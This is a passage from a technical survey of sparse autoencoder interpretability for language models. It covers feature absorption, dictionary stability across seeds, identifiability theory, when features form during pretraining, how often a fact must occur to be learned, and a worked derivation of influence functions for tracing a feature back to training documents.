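Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. The average penalty is then 0.30λ with separate latents and 0.27λ with absorption. Both dictionaries have two latents and no reconstruction error, so training should favor absorption. Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies in an experiment with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one occurred only in the presence of another. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, by freeing one of the k places for another latent.

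They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. More training text doesn't seem to help. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 1–10% of the usual amount often had less absorption than those trained on the full amount.

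A gap in a latent's activations is therefore weak evidence about the model's training. The "starts with S" latent fails to activate on "short" entirely because of the dictionary, so the gap doesn't show that the model never learned how the word is spelled.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues looked for a latent for each borough. They put the borough's name into a short prompt, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

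The model can have a feature even when the search finds no latent for it. The model has information about the other boroughs, but the dictionary may have been too small to give each one a latent, or the feature may be clearer at another layer. The latent could also exist but rank sixth. Or a combination of broader latents may represent the borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The model itself might also represent some boroughs by combining broader features instead of having a separate direction for each, which limits what we can conclude about the model from the boroughs.

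Whether a concept gets its own latent depends strongly on how often it occurs. The researchers checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each dictionary, they found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a latent. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of working latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Working latents | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs about once in |
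|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

(The last column rounds the rule to whole millions. The measured thresholds were slightly rarer.)

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. But the frequencies come from a stand-in for the dictionary's training text, which was very similar to the text used to pretrain Claude. So the result can't separate how often a concept must appear in the dictionary's training text from how often it must appear in Claude's. The next section covers that question.

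Features can also be lost in the reconstruction error, which made up as much as 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. In the GPT-2 series of Leask and colleagues, the first doubling in size cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%. Making the dictionary 128 times larger cut it by 58%. Some of the remaining error is probably features that a larger dictionary would pick up, such as "make sure". But Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that part of the error can't be broken down linearly. If so, adding more latents of the same kind might never capture that part.

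### Changing the dictionary's text

Ghosh and colleagues tested how much text a dictionary needs. They trained SAEs for three language models on random samples of activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. In Gemma 2 2B, even the smallest sample gave reconstructions only modestly worse than the reference, but few of the latents were the same. With a BatchTopK SAE, only 2% of them had a strict match in the reference dictionary after 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million.

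Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations nearly as well as each other while sharing almost no latents, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that a particular latent would turn up again in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found plenty of disagreement even between dictionaries trained on identical text, so the smaller samples don't explain all of the mismatch.

The choice of text matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with picking activations as far as possible from those already picked, which over-represents unusual ones. The second method produced latents with higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of the comparisons, but its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well. Both samples came from the same collection of web pages. Replacing web pages with computer code, for example, would change the dictionary's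 training data far more.

### Dictionaries for untrained models

If a latent would appear even in a model that has learned nothing, no training document can have caused it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, looked for such latents by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. They used models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made several versions of each:

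- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors for each token;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector every time a token occurred.

They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The random models scored about as well as the trained one in many settings, especially at larger sizes. The control scored close to chance.

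As with the single-token latents in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model, the likely explanation is that each token still enters the model as its own vector, which an SAE can learn to recognise. In the control, tokens have no consistent vectors for an SAE to recognise. The researchers also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, and the results fit this account. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, and latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

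The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to the scores than to the dictionaries. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title emphasizes the metrics. They also cite results that did show a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and in models that play chess, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones.

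What this implies for tracing depends on the latent. A latent that fires on a single token could easily be a product of the input, but it is hard to see how a model with random weights could produce the latent in Claude that distinguishes functions that add from functions that multiply.

### When does theory guarantee the same answer?

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it. Under the definition in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), independent training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same decoder directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The definition doesn't mention the model's true features because nobody can check a dictionary against them. But if the runs disagree, they can't all have found the true features.

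Nelson and colleagues prove that having the same dictionary isn't enough, because two encoders can use it differently. The dictionary of coloured shapes shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains a blue square and a red circle. Then

blue square + red circle = blue + square + red + circle = red square + blue circle.

The first and last descriptions use the same dictionary, and each has two active latents and reconstructs the activation perfectly. The loss favours neither, so two training runs may end up with different ones.

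A classical condition called the restricted isometry property rules this out. It requires that, for some small δ and every code z with few active latents,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where Dz is the vector that the code reconstructs. Subtracting one of the two descriptions above from the other gives a code with strengths 1, 1, −1 and −1. Its squared length is 4, but it reconstructs to zero, so the condition fails.

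Checking the condition is impractical for a real dictionary, because 16,000 latents can form nearly 3 quadrillion sets of four. Nelson and colleagues instead require it only for latents that are active on some pair of inputs in the data. They show that the activations are then nearly identifiable, provided that the reconstruction error is low, the data are dense enough, and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, which rules out two latents always being active together. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues also redesigned the TopK SAE to meet these conditions more closely, and report that it became more stable and reconstructed activations better.

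In a related result, Ghosh and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of it will match one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, that both samples represent the same distribution, that training finds the best possible dictionary, and that only one dictionary is best. The last two assumptions are doubtful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss, where training can get stuck, and the weekday circle shows how several dictionaries could be equally good.

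Other results do guarantee recovery of the true features, but only under strict conditions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Cui and colleagues proved that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions never overlap positively. The three directions in the earlier triangle meet the second condition. But at most 2d directions in a d-dimensional space can meet it, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow. Related latents in Claude also tend to point in similar directions, so the condition is unlikely to hold for real models.

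Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, think the problem is the SAE's objective, which covers only one layer and ignores how the model transforms activations from each layer to the next. They approximate this transformation with a matrix and prove that, under their assumptions, its eigenvalues can be recovered from enough data. The eigenvalues are a kind of fingerprint of the model, but they don't correspond to readable concepts, and the associated directions predicted the effects of ablations less well than ordinary principal components in a standard test. Dhor and Chen conclude that the objects that can be identified are different from the ones people can read. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, but their method gives no way to trace a concept.

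### Testing a latent before tracing it

Since theory gives no guarantee for the dictionaries in use, anyone who wants to trace a latent has to test whether it is stable. The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. Train several more dictionaries that differ only in their seed, and look for the latent in each. Paulo and Belrose's criterion is a reasonable start: the same partner by encoder and decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both.
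2. Compare the activations of the matched latents on new text. A cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45°, so two matched latents can fire on different passages.
3. Repeat the search with a dictionary of another size and with a fresh sample of text. If the latent has split, check whether the narrower latents together cover the same passages.
4. If labels are available, train a probe for the concept and read the passages where the probe detects it but the latent is inactive. These may reveal absorption.
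5. Train a dictionary on a randomised copy of the model. If it contains a latent that fires on the same text, the original latent may owe nothing to the model's training.

The seeds in the first step must differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of them are therefore not independent evidence.

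A latent that passes the first three steps is reproducible, but that doesn't show it is a feature of the model. Training with the same penalty pushes every dictionary to absorb "starts with S" into the latent for "short", so the "starts with S" latent may fail to fire on "short" with every seed. The fourth and fifth steps are meant to catch errors that all the dictionaries share.

If a latent doesn't recur in another dictionary, the model may still have the feature, and the researcher can look for something more stable to trace. One option is a group of latents, or the subspace they span, if that recurs when the individual latents don't. If there are labelled texts for the concept, it is simpler to use the difference between average activations, described in the previous section, which depends on the choice of texts but not on a random seed or a dictionary.

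## When do features form in pretraining, and how often must a concept occur?

Once a feature has passed tests like these, two methods can begin to connect it to pretraining with fairly little computation. One is to check the model's checkpoints to see when the feature appears. The other is to count how often concepts occur in the pretraining text and check whether the model represents the common ones better. Neither method identifies a specific document. A prior question is why learning to predict the next token should produce feature directions at all.

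### Why prediction might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) address this question in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* with a simplified model of text, in which a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", underlies both the context and the next token. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The model then picks the gender at random, with probabilities that depend on the concepts already fixed, and the full set of concepts determines the word, here "king" or "queen".

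A language model scores a token by multiplying a vector for the context, f(x), by a vector for the token, g(token). The log-odds of two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their vectors:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)).

Suppose the female word is a quarter as likely as the male one in every context that leaves gender open. The left side is then always log ¼, or −1.39, for "queen" and "king" as well as for "woman" and "man". The differences queen − king and woman − man therefore have the same dot product with every such context vector, so they are identical within the space those vectors span. This would explain why adding "woman" to "king" and subtracting "man" gives roughly "queen".

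These odds aren't constant in real text, since a sentence about bishops and one about midwives leave gender open to different degrees. The second argument therefore uses contexts that make the gender clear, where one of the two words should have a probability near zero. Each such context adds a term like exp(−f(x) · v) to the loss, where v is queen − king. The term shrinks as v grows along f(x) but never reaches zero, so training keeps lengthening v until the added part outweighs the initial value of v. The contexts that make gender clear determine the direction of the added part, and they are the same for woman − man. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two differences end up parallel in a simplified version of the training problem.

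This held in their simulations of three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, where the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The researchers also averaged the differences between LLaMA-2 7B's vectors for the same passages in French and Spanish, and compared the result with 27 directions built from pairs of words. The related directions were the most similar, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

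The theory assumes that all concepts are binary and that every combination of concepts has its own token. It also lets the context vectors take any value, whereas a real model has to compute them. It covers only the vectors at the end of the model, while most dictionaries describe vectors in the middle. A bigger problem is that it doesn't explain why a model would represent some concepts linearly but not others.

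Concepts that aren't binary, such as the months of the year, need another explanation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that how often two months occur together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, counting December as next to January. For example, January and March occur together as often as June and August. They prove that word-embedding models trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle, and their predictions also match large language models.

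### Following a feature through training

To find when features form, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*) and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025, *Crosscoding Through Time*) each trained a single crosscoder on several checkpoints. This avoids a problem with training a separate SAE on each checkpoint and looking for the same latent in all of them, which is that a latent may be missing from an early dictionary only because of the seed.

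| | Ge and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B |
| Checkpoints per crosscoder | 32, from step 0 to the last step | Two or three, chosen around jumps in accuracy or activations |
| Latents | Up to 98,304 | 16,384 |
| Text for the crosscoder | 800 million tokens of a public collection | 400 million tokens, sampled from the model's own pretraining data for Pythia and OLMo |
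| Measure at each checkpoint | Length of the latent's decoder direction | Share of the latent's effect on a grammar task |

The first measure works because the sparsity penalty grows with both the latent's activation and the length of its direction. A latent that doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations only adds to the loss there, so training shrinks its direction for that checkpoint towards zero. Ge and colleagues checked this by training probes to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a latent was active. The probes did worse when the latent's direction at that checkpoint was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

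Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present before training began, dipped and recovered around step 128 (a step is one update of the model's weights), and then slowly faded. These are probably the same kind of latent that Heap and colleagues found in random models. The others began to form around step 1,000 of Pythia's 143,000, after about 2 billion of roughly 286 billion training tokens, or 0.7% of training. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. Most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, but that doesn't mean they lasted for 60% of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000.

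Latents' directions also changed sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then rotated more slowly. A direction taken from the finished model therefore works poorly for finding the same feature in the first 1,000 steps.

By then the model's loss had already dropped a long way. Its predictions had quickly matched how common each token is and how often one token follows another, and the loss was approaching the lowest value achievable with those statistics alone. Ge and colleagues therefore propose that pretraining has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

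They also estimated how much of the activation space the latents take up. To score a latent, they projected every latent's direction, including its own, onto that latent's direction and added up the squared lengths of the projections. The score is the squared length of the latent's own direction divided by that sum. In the triangle used earlier to explain superposition, each direction scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions in a plane. In Pythia-160M, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions. The researchers think the model compresses its early latents to make room for new ones.

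The two phases also appeared in two other seeds of Pythia-160M and in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, and they remained when the crosscoder used different text or half as many checkpoints. But all of these are small or old models, and the public checkpoints of OLMo and BLOOM start too late to show the first phase. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) uses interventions to test when a sparse part of the activations is enough to preserve a model's behaviour. It reports that the timing varies across seven models, so the figure of step 1,000 probably doesn't hold for models in general.

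A crosscoder can also be wrong about when a feature formed. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long stretches of repeated text, each present during a separate period of training. Larger dictionaries contained more such latents, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Someone who looked only at the last latent would wrongly conclude that the model learned to detect repetition late. Splitting a feature across periods in this way was rare and mostly affected latents that fire often.

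Even when a feature's formation is dated correctly, training also shapes the feature at other times. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how much the next-token loss depends on a concept's directions at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 1B. They used probes to find the directions for 12 concepts, such as part of speech, and calculated the share of the loss's squared gradient along them. For example, 10 random directions out of 2,000 would capture 0.5% on average, so a share of 2% would be four times chance. They then corrected for what a probe trained on arbitrary labels would show.

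This pressure first peaked before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. For some concepts it rose again much later. If that reflects learning, the documents that shaped a concept may be spread across all of pretraining rather than concentrated just before the feature appeared. However, the gradients were computed on a fixed sample of Wikipedia text, not the training batches, so they show where the loss was sensitive rather than what training changed.

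### From single tokens to grammar

Simple features tend to come first, but the tendency is weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. The rating's correlation with the time the latent peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in peak time.

The order is clearer for particular kinds of latent. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense, because continuing a sequence requires knowing what followed the current token last time. In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that recognise a phrase between subject and verb, such as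 "near the desk" in "The teachers near the desk are". Three latents had the largest effect on the verb at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it predicted the verb.

Bayazit and colleagues measured use more directly. They estimated how much ablating a latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, and divided each effect by the total. A latent with effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 would get shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Some of the latents from Pythia-1B show the general trend:

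| What the latent detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. Nearly all of the preposition latent's effect therefore appeared after that, and accuracy alone would not have shown the change.

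BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, showed a similar shift. Many of the latents found early in training fired in only one language, such as a detector for the main verb in English. Later ones fired in several, including a latent for "boss" that responds to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". By the end of training, the latents that mattered most for agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those written in Latin script. Hindi shared far fewer latents with the other languages, and most of those it shared were for punctuation.

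The researchers based these descriptions on their own interpretation of the strongest examples for about ten latents per checkpoint. The shares also don't show absolute size, since effects ten times smaller would give the same shares. The shift towards abstraction is plausible, and both groups found it, but the evidence for it comes from far fewer latents than the evidence that dates features to step 1,000.

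### How often must a fact occur?

Checkpoints show when a model learned something but not how much text it needed. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* using facts, because one can count how often two terms, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together. They took 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, involving about 10,000 names and other terms. They dropped one relation from the analysis, the continent a landmark is on, because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time.

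The representations they studied are maps, not latents. Let s be the activation vector at the subject in a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts the object. A relation is linear if a single matrix W and offset b give

o ≈ Ws + b

for almost every subject, so that the same map takes France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Merullo and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples, by averaging the slope of the model's own computation. A latent stands for one concept, whereas a map like this connects many pairs of concepts, so the results don't carry over automatically.

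They tested each map by using it to edit the model's vector for the subject. For example, if the model says that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, the map is used to compute a change to the Miles Davis vector that should make the model say "guitar" instead. The share of edits that work is called causality. They preferred this measure to checking whether the map predicts the same object as the model, because an early checkpoint often gives the same answer to everything, which is easy to match.

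Counting co-occurrences was harder, because search tools can count terms in a whole dataset but not in the data a model had been trained on by a given step. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with enough information to rebuild its training batches in order. The researchers searched these batches, about 2 trillion tokens, and counted a co-occurrence whenever the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence. This took about a day on 900 processors. They then tested the maps at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training. For GPT-J, an older open model, they had only the final version and counts for whole documents.

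A relation's causality correlated strongly (0.82) with how often its subject and object co-occurred on average, and less strongly with counts of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Causality averaged more than 0.9 for relations whose average co-occurrence count exceeded about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

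The thresholds held at every checkpoint, so the number of co-occurrences so far mattered, not the stage of training. If pairs co-occur once in every 100 million tokens, for example, OLMo-7B would pass the threshold after about 100 billion tokens, and pairs ten times rarer would take a trillion.

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left open whether the frequency a concept needs to get a latent depends on the dictionary's training text or the model's. Merullo and colleagues didn't use a dictionary, so their thresholds depend only on the model's training text. A relation with 50 pairs that each co-occur 1,000 times has 50,000 examples, or one in every 40 million tokens by the end of OLMo's training. A concept had to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a latent in the largest dictionary for Claude. The models and representations differ too much for a proper comparison,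 but this is weak evidence that a model can represent things too rare for its dictionary to capture.

Some relations below these thresholds also had good linear maps, so the thresholds aren't minimums. A model can also answer correctly about a relation without a good linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the constellation for 84% of stars, but the relation's causality was only 44%, and its pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. Conversely, the map from foods to their countries at one point reached 65% causality while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Such gaps had mostly closed by the end of training.

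Frequency may also be a proxy for variety of context. Countries and their capitals co-occur more often than stars and their constellations, but they probably also appear in a wider range of sentences, and either could produce a better map. Merullo and colleagues say they can't make causal claims because that would require pretraining the model again with different counts, which is too expensive. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation dropped to 0.42, perhaps because pair counts are a worse measure of how often a text expresses such a relation.

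### Guessing the data from the model

If a term's frequency in the pretraining data affects the model's representations, it should be possible to estimate that frequency from them. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the frequency from the quality of the relation's map and the model's confidence and accuracy on the fact. They always tested it on a relation it hadn't been trained on.

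For objects, such as "The Beatles" as the band of John Lennon, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was a factor of about 8 (2.1 in the natural logarithm), compared with about 67 without the information about the maps. Predictions of how often a subject and object occur together were off by a factor of about 7, but this was only slightly better than always guessing the average, because these counts vary so little.

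The method partly transferred to another model. After training on OLMo, it placed 65% of the object counts for GPT-J within a factor of ten, compared with 31% for guessing the average. In the opposite direction, the figures were only 49% and 41%. Individual predictions for GPT-J ranged from very good to useless:

| Subject and object | Predicted count of the object | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
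| Menangle Park, Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times |
| Prince William, Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times |
| Prince Harry, Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times |
| Arcturus, Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times |

The two predictions of Princess Diana's count differ by a factor of 44 depending on which son is the subject, although she has only one true count. The researchers suggest the method for models whose weights are public but whose data are secret. With errors this large, the method could help tell common terms from rare ones across many examples, but it isn't reliable for a single name.

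### Number lines

Numbers offer another test, since integers are easy to count and have a natural order. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four pretraining corpora and fitted

count(N) ∝ N^α.

With α = −1, the number 10 occurs 100 times as often as 1,000, and with α = −0.5 only 10 times as often. The activations of nine models trained on these corpora were then projected onto a line to measure how strongly it squeezes large numbers together. Models trained on corpora with relatively more large numbers had less compressed lines, and models with less compression were better at identifying the larger of two numbers.

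The nine models were trained on only four corpora, which differ in much more than their integers. The number line may also be partly an illusion. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites Levy and Geva, who found that models represent a number digit by digit, with each digit on its own circle, rather than as a single magnitude. Frequency is also hard to separate from size, because small numbers are more common. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.84 between how often a number occurs and how much its representation varies, based on just 26 numbers.

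*Convergent Evolution* (2026) goes further by changing the data while keeping everything else fixed. It trained 300-million-parameter models on altered text, in one case replacing each passage's numbers with those from another passage. This preserved the overall frequencies of numbers but removed their relation to the surrounding words. The models still learned representations that repeat at regular intervals along the number line, so the frequencies are enough to produce that pattern. Other aspects of the geometry depended on several signals in the data, including how numbers occur together. These results are causal evidence, but they concern a property of the whole corpus.

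### Why counts don't lead to a document

This kind of evidence can suggest which sorts of text a representation depends on and roughly how much of that text a model needs. It could, for instance, help researchers plan a retraining experiment, because removing a handful of documents about a pair that occurs 100,000 times would be very unlikely to change anything.

But a count treats all occurrences as interchangeable. If a pair co-occurs in 1,200 training sequences, the count is the same whether the model learned the fact from an encyclopedia, a set of quiz questions or hundreds of copies of one web page. The count also can't show whether removing one sequence would matter more than removing another. Some of the documents may account for most of what the model learned about the pair, but finding them requires a method that estimates each document's effect separately.

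The relevant documents may not be the ones that mention the concept most directly. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the embeddings, as long as the embeddings had a moderate number of dimensions. They suggest that a hidden variable, which for months would be the time of year, also affects which other words appear near each month. A sentence about snow in December and another about snow in January both help place those months next to each other, but a search for texts that list the months in order would find neither.

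## How can the effect of one document on a feature be estimated?

The effect of a document on a feature is the difference between the feature in the finished model and the same feature in a model trained without that document. Write θ(D) for the weights that come from training on a set of documents D, and φ for a number that measures the feature, such as the average activation of one direction on a fixed set of texts. Then

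effect of z = φ(θ(D)) − φ(θ(D without z)).

A positive effect means that the document strengthened the feature. The definition is counterfactual, so measuring the effect directly requires training the second model without the document, using the same random seed and keeping the remaining documents in the same order. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs, so researchers have to estimate the effect.

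Even with the second model, it isn't obvious what to measure, because latents' directions rotate during training, as Ge and colleagues found. A direction taken from the original model may therefore fit the feature poorly in a model retrained from scratch, making the feature seem weaker when only its direction has changed. Retraining from a late checkpoint or training a crosscoder on both models reduces this problem.

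### Activation, wording and facts

Finding the documents that activate a feature is much easier than estimating their effect on it, because it only requires running the finished model over its training text. A latent for Arabic script will fire on nearly any Arabic document, but if the model was trained on a million of them, removing one would change almost nothing.

Searching for documents that share the model's wording is also easy with the right index. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) did this for the OLMo models. Its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so all occurrences of a phrase are adjacent. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. The system finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data, keeps those made of the rarest tokens, and retrieves up to ten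 documents for each. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found documents containing those words.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the response. The model might have written the same sentence without them, and a document that taught it the fact in other words would not appear in the results. *OLMoTrace* can also miss a lightly edited source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on excerpts longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the match and left only short fragments that many documents share.

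Searching for documents that state the same fact avoids the problem with wording, but the model may have learned the fact from other documents. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They took 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and ranked the training texts for each fact in several ways. One ranking used BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to texts that share words with the query, especially rare words. Another used their own method, TrackStar, a gradient-based relative of the influence functions derived below.

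They judged each ranking by whether its top texts stated the fact and whether those texts affected the model. To measure the effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, a test they call a tail-patch. BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding texts that raised the probability. Many of TrackStar's top texts stated the fact, but others only supported the answer indirectly, by making a common name or a type of answer more likely. For instance, a passage about other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer for any college.

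The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, since a gradient predicts the effect of one small training step. It also measures the effect of training on a text once more at the end, which may differ from the effect of never training on it. The result still shows that searching for statements of a fact can't replace searching for influence, though the two kinds of search gave more similar results in larger models and with more training.

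### Deriving an influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of a document from the finished model, without retraining. It comes from statistics, where Hampel introduced it in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n documents,

R(θ) = (L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)) / n.

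The derivation gives one document slightly more weight and works out how the minimum moves:

1. Add a small extra weight ε to document z, so that the new weights θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). Since z already has a weight of 1/n, removing it means setting ε = −1/n.
2. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
3. The slope of R was zero at θ̂. For a small move away from there, it is approximately H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R.
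4. Substituting this into step 2 and solving gives θ_ε − θ̂ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the slope of φ gives the change in φ, and dividing by ε gives the influence:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive influence means that giving the document more weight raises φ. If φ is a feature's activation, a positive influence means that the document strengthens the feature. Many papers instead use the loss on a test text as φ, so a positive influence means that the document makes the model's prediction worse.

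Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its loss on a data point z is ½(θ − z)², and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is the mean, 3. Let φ = 2θ, which is 6. The slope of φ is 2, the Hessian is 1, and the slope of the loss on the data point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. The influence of that point is therefore −2 × 1 × (−3) = 6, and removing it should change φ by −6/3 = −2. The actual change is −3, because the mean without that point is 1.5 and φ is 3.

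| Point removed | Slope of its loss | Influence | Predicted change in φ | True change in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | +1.33 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 6 | −3 | 6 | −2 | −3 |

The predictions have the right signs and the right order, but each is too small by a third because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with all three points present, and removing one point reduces that curvature by a third. With n points, the true change in this example is n/(n − 1) times the prediction, so the error would be negligible with a million points. Neural networks have other sources of error that more data doesn't remove.

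### The Hessian and its cost

In the example the Hessian was 1 and made no difference. With more weights, it accounts for how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Suppose a document's gradient is equally large for two weights, but the average loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first. Changing the first weight would make the model's other predictions much worse, so the minimum shifts 100 times less in that direction. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference.

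The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. A single layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 17 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 280 trillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It was the first paper to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters.

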